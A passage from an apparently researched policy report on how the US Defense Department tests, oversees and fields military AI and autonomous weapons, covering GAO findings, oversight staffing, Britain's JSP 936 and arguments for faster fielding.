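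The documents also set few numerical standards. They call for "rigorous" testing and "sufficient confidence" without fixing a maximum error rate or a number of trials. This is partly unavoidable, because a rifle sight and a missile interceptor need different standards. But a program could call 300 error-free trials rigorous, although they only support a claim that the error rate is below about one in 100. The directive assigns a senior official to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the Pentagon could add numerical standards without replacing the whole policy.

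The directive also leaves human control undefined. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Just Security notes that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Its example is a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. The answer could determine whether the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and so avoids the senior review.

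Software can also change a weapon's category. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone but in practice has needed an operator's permission to attack. Removing that step might take only a software update or a new operating procedure. The directive requires a new review when a modified weapon falls substantially outside an earlier approval, so the rule works if somebody notices and reports the change.

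### Thirty days to adopt a model

An eight-week operational test that began the day a model was released would have 26 days left at the strategy's deadline. That would be a score of about 46 (26/56 × 100) on the Budget Office's measure of concurrency.

The deadline doesn't require putting every new model into a weapon. Staff can accept more errors from a model that drafts letters than from one that ranks targets. But Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy left the method of adoption to later guidance, so it did not specify how much testing each use needs.

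President Trump's June memorandum partly addresses the problem of changing software. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would let a headquarters keep the version it has tested. But a separate instruction to make the most advanced models available "without delay" gives the headquarters a reason to replace that version. Unless testers can check a new model quickly, the headquarters will have to choose between a tested model and a current one.

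Kane and Chaudhry criticised the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance, the work of showing that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and for directing no money to it. The first criticism is a little too strong. The memorandum ordered the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. It also asked officials to plan an AI test range. But it made the range depend on available funds, and standard methods don't help much without people to apply them.

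The Pentagon also missed the strategy's July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August.

Suppliers' restrictions on how their models are used now provide less of a second check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a new Pentagon policy requires AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the association called unprecedented coercive action against it. A government has good reasons not to let a company decide how it fights, but it must then rely more on its own tests.

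### Whether the rules are staffed and followed

In December 2025, GAO compared the department's wider test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital models that engineers update with real data, and collecting users' opinions throughout. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a news account of the review, reported that the policies were not fully consistent with these practices. The individual services' policies generally added little.

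GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to include agreements with users in its test plans so that it would keep getting their feedback. That rejection is surprising after the poorly reported faults on Gettysburg, though the Navy may have other ways to hear from sailors.

In October 2026 GAO reported on the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022. The office had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) also reports that nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished and that the main coordinating council had gone months without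 meeting. These two details deserve more caution because Bureaucracy Times is a little-known news site, though its vacancy figure matches Oliverio's.

According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), GAO also found that AI projects did not always closely follow the guidelines. The projects it surveyed included software for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. This does not show that any of those weapons is unsafe, and some guidelines may not suit particular projects.

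The guidelines do have some binding force, however, because the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. The manual requires test plans to show this consistency and refers testers to a responsible AI toolkit for the details. A binding rule therefore depends partly on guidance from an office where seven of ten posts are empty. Exceptions to the manual go to the test office, which has also lost many staff since 2025.

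The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would put the directive's review process into law, which would also put it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. The bill would specify criteria for testing and create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record could be especially useful, because a list of near misses would be harder to ignore than the anecdotes about Patriot before 2003.

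### Britain's single rulebook

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main policy on military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. The first part is a directive that defence organisations must follow, and it covers AI throughout defence, including planning tools as well as weapons. This avoids the gap in American guidance, which has a directive for weapons and a manual that leaves out generative AI. Each British defence organisation must also appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

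But Britain has no close equivalent of the American test office. It also publishes few test results, so there is little public evidence of whether its broader policy leads to better tests.

### The case for fielding sooner

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also harms soldiers, who keep fighting with older equipment while testers study its replacement. The June memorandum says "undue bureaucracy" has slowed the adoption of AI, and argues that AI can protect troops and make attacks more precise, with less harm to civilians. GAO found in 2025 that major weapons were expected to take about 12 years to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years in its 2019 figures.

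Speed is especially valuable for software, because an enemy can change its jamming or tactics within weeks. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, describes how the Navy updated the Aegis combat system on ships at sea in 2024. It also reports that the Pentagon awarded some Replicator contracts in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. Schmidt approved the AI test manual when he directed the test office, so the argument for speed doesn't come only from people who dislike testing.

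One way to choose between fielding a system now and testing it first is to compare expected deaths. Suppose a new defensive system would save two lives a month, and a thorough test would delay it by six months. The delay would lead to 12 deaths. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the system has a fault that would kill 50 people before anyone corrected it, and that the test would certainly find it. Testing would then prevent five deaths on average, fewer than the delay would cause, so the system should go to the troops at once. If the chance of a fault were 30 per cent, testing would prevent 15 deaths on average, and the troops should wait.

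The case for speed is stronger when faults are repaired quickly. If users noticed the same fault immediately and developers corrected it after five deaths instead of 50, a six-month test would not be worthwhile even at 30 per cent. Such quick detection and repair is a reasonable assumption for a cheap drone that keeps missing its target, but much less so for a targeting database, because an attack on the wrong building can look like a success until someone investigates.

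Uncrewed systems offer another way to save time. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) recommended broadening test safety rules because the risk to human life differs when nobody is aboard. Testers could then try harder manoeuvres sooner, though they would still have to protect people nearby, such as the captain who was thrown from the towboat. CNAS also warned that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations, so these tests would need to measure whether the mission succeeded.

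Schmidt and colleagues support rapid updates but see a problem with the current pace, citing a Defense Science Board study that found a widening gap between fielding and testing. AI also helps programmers write more code, and the Pentagon has had procedures for such work since 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). That could leave testers with more changes to check each month. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using AI to generate test cases and letting good developmental evidence count towards the operational verdict, which could save time, but they insist that independent testing is still necessary and that simulation cannot fully replace real-world trials.

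Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its old barriers, but they object that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. In May it increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in test facilities or staff. They also think haste can be self-defeating, because operators who don't know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it. That may happen with some crews, although the Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake of trusting their system too much.
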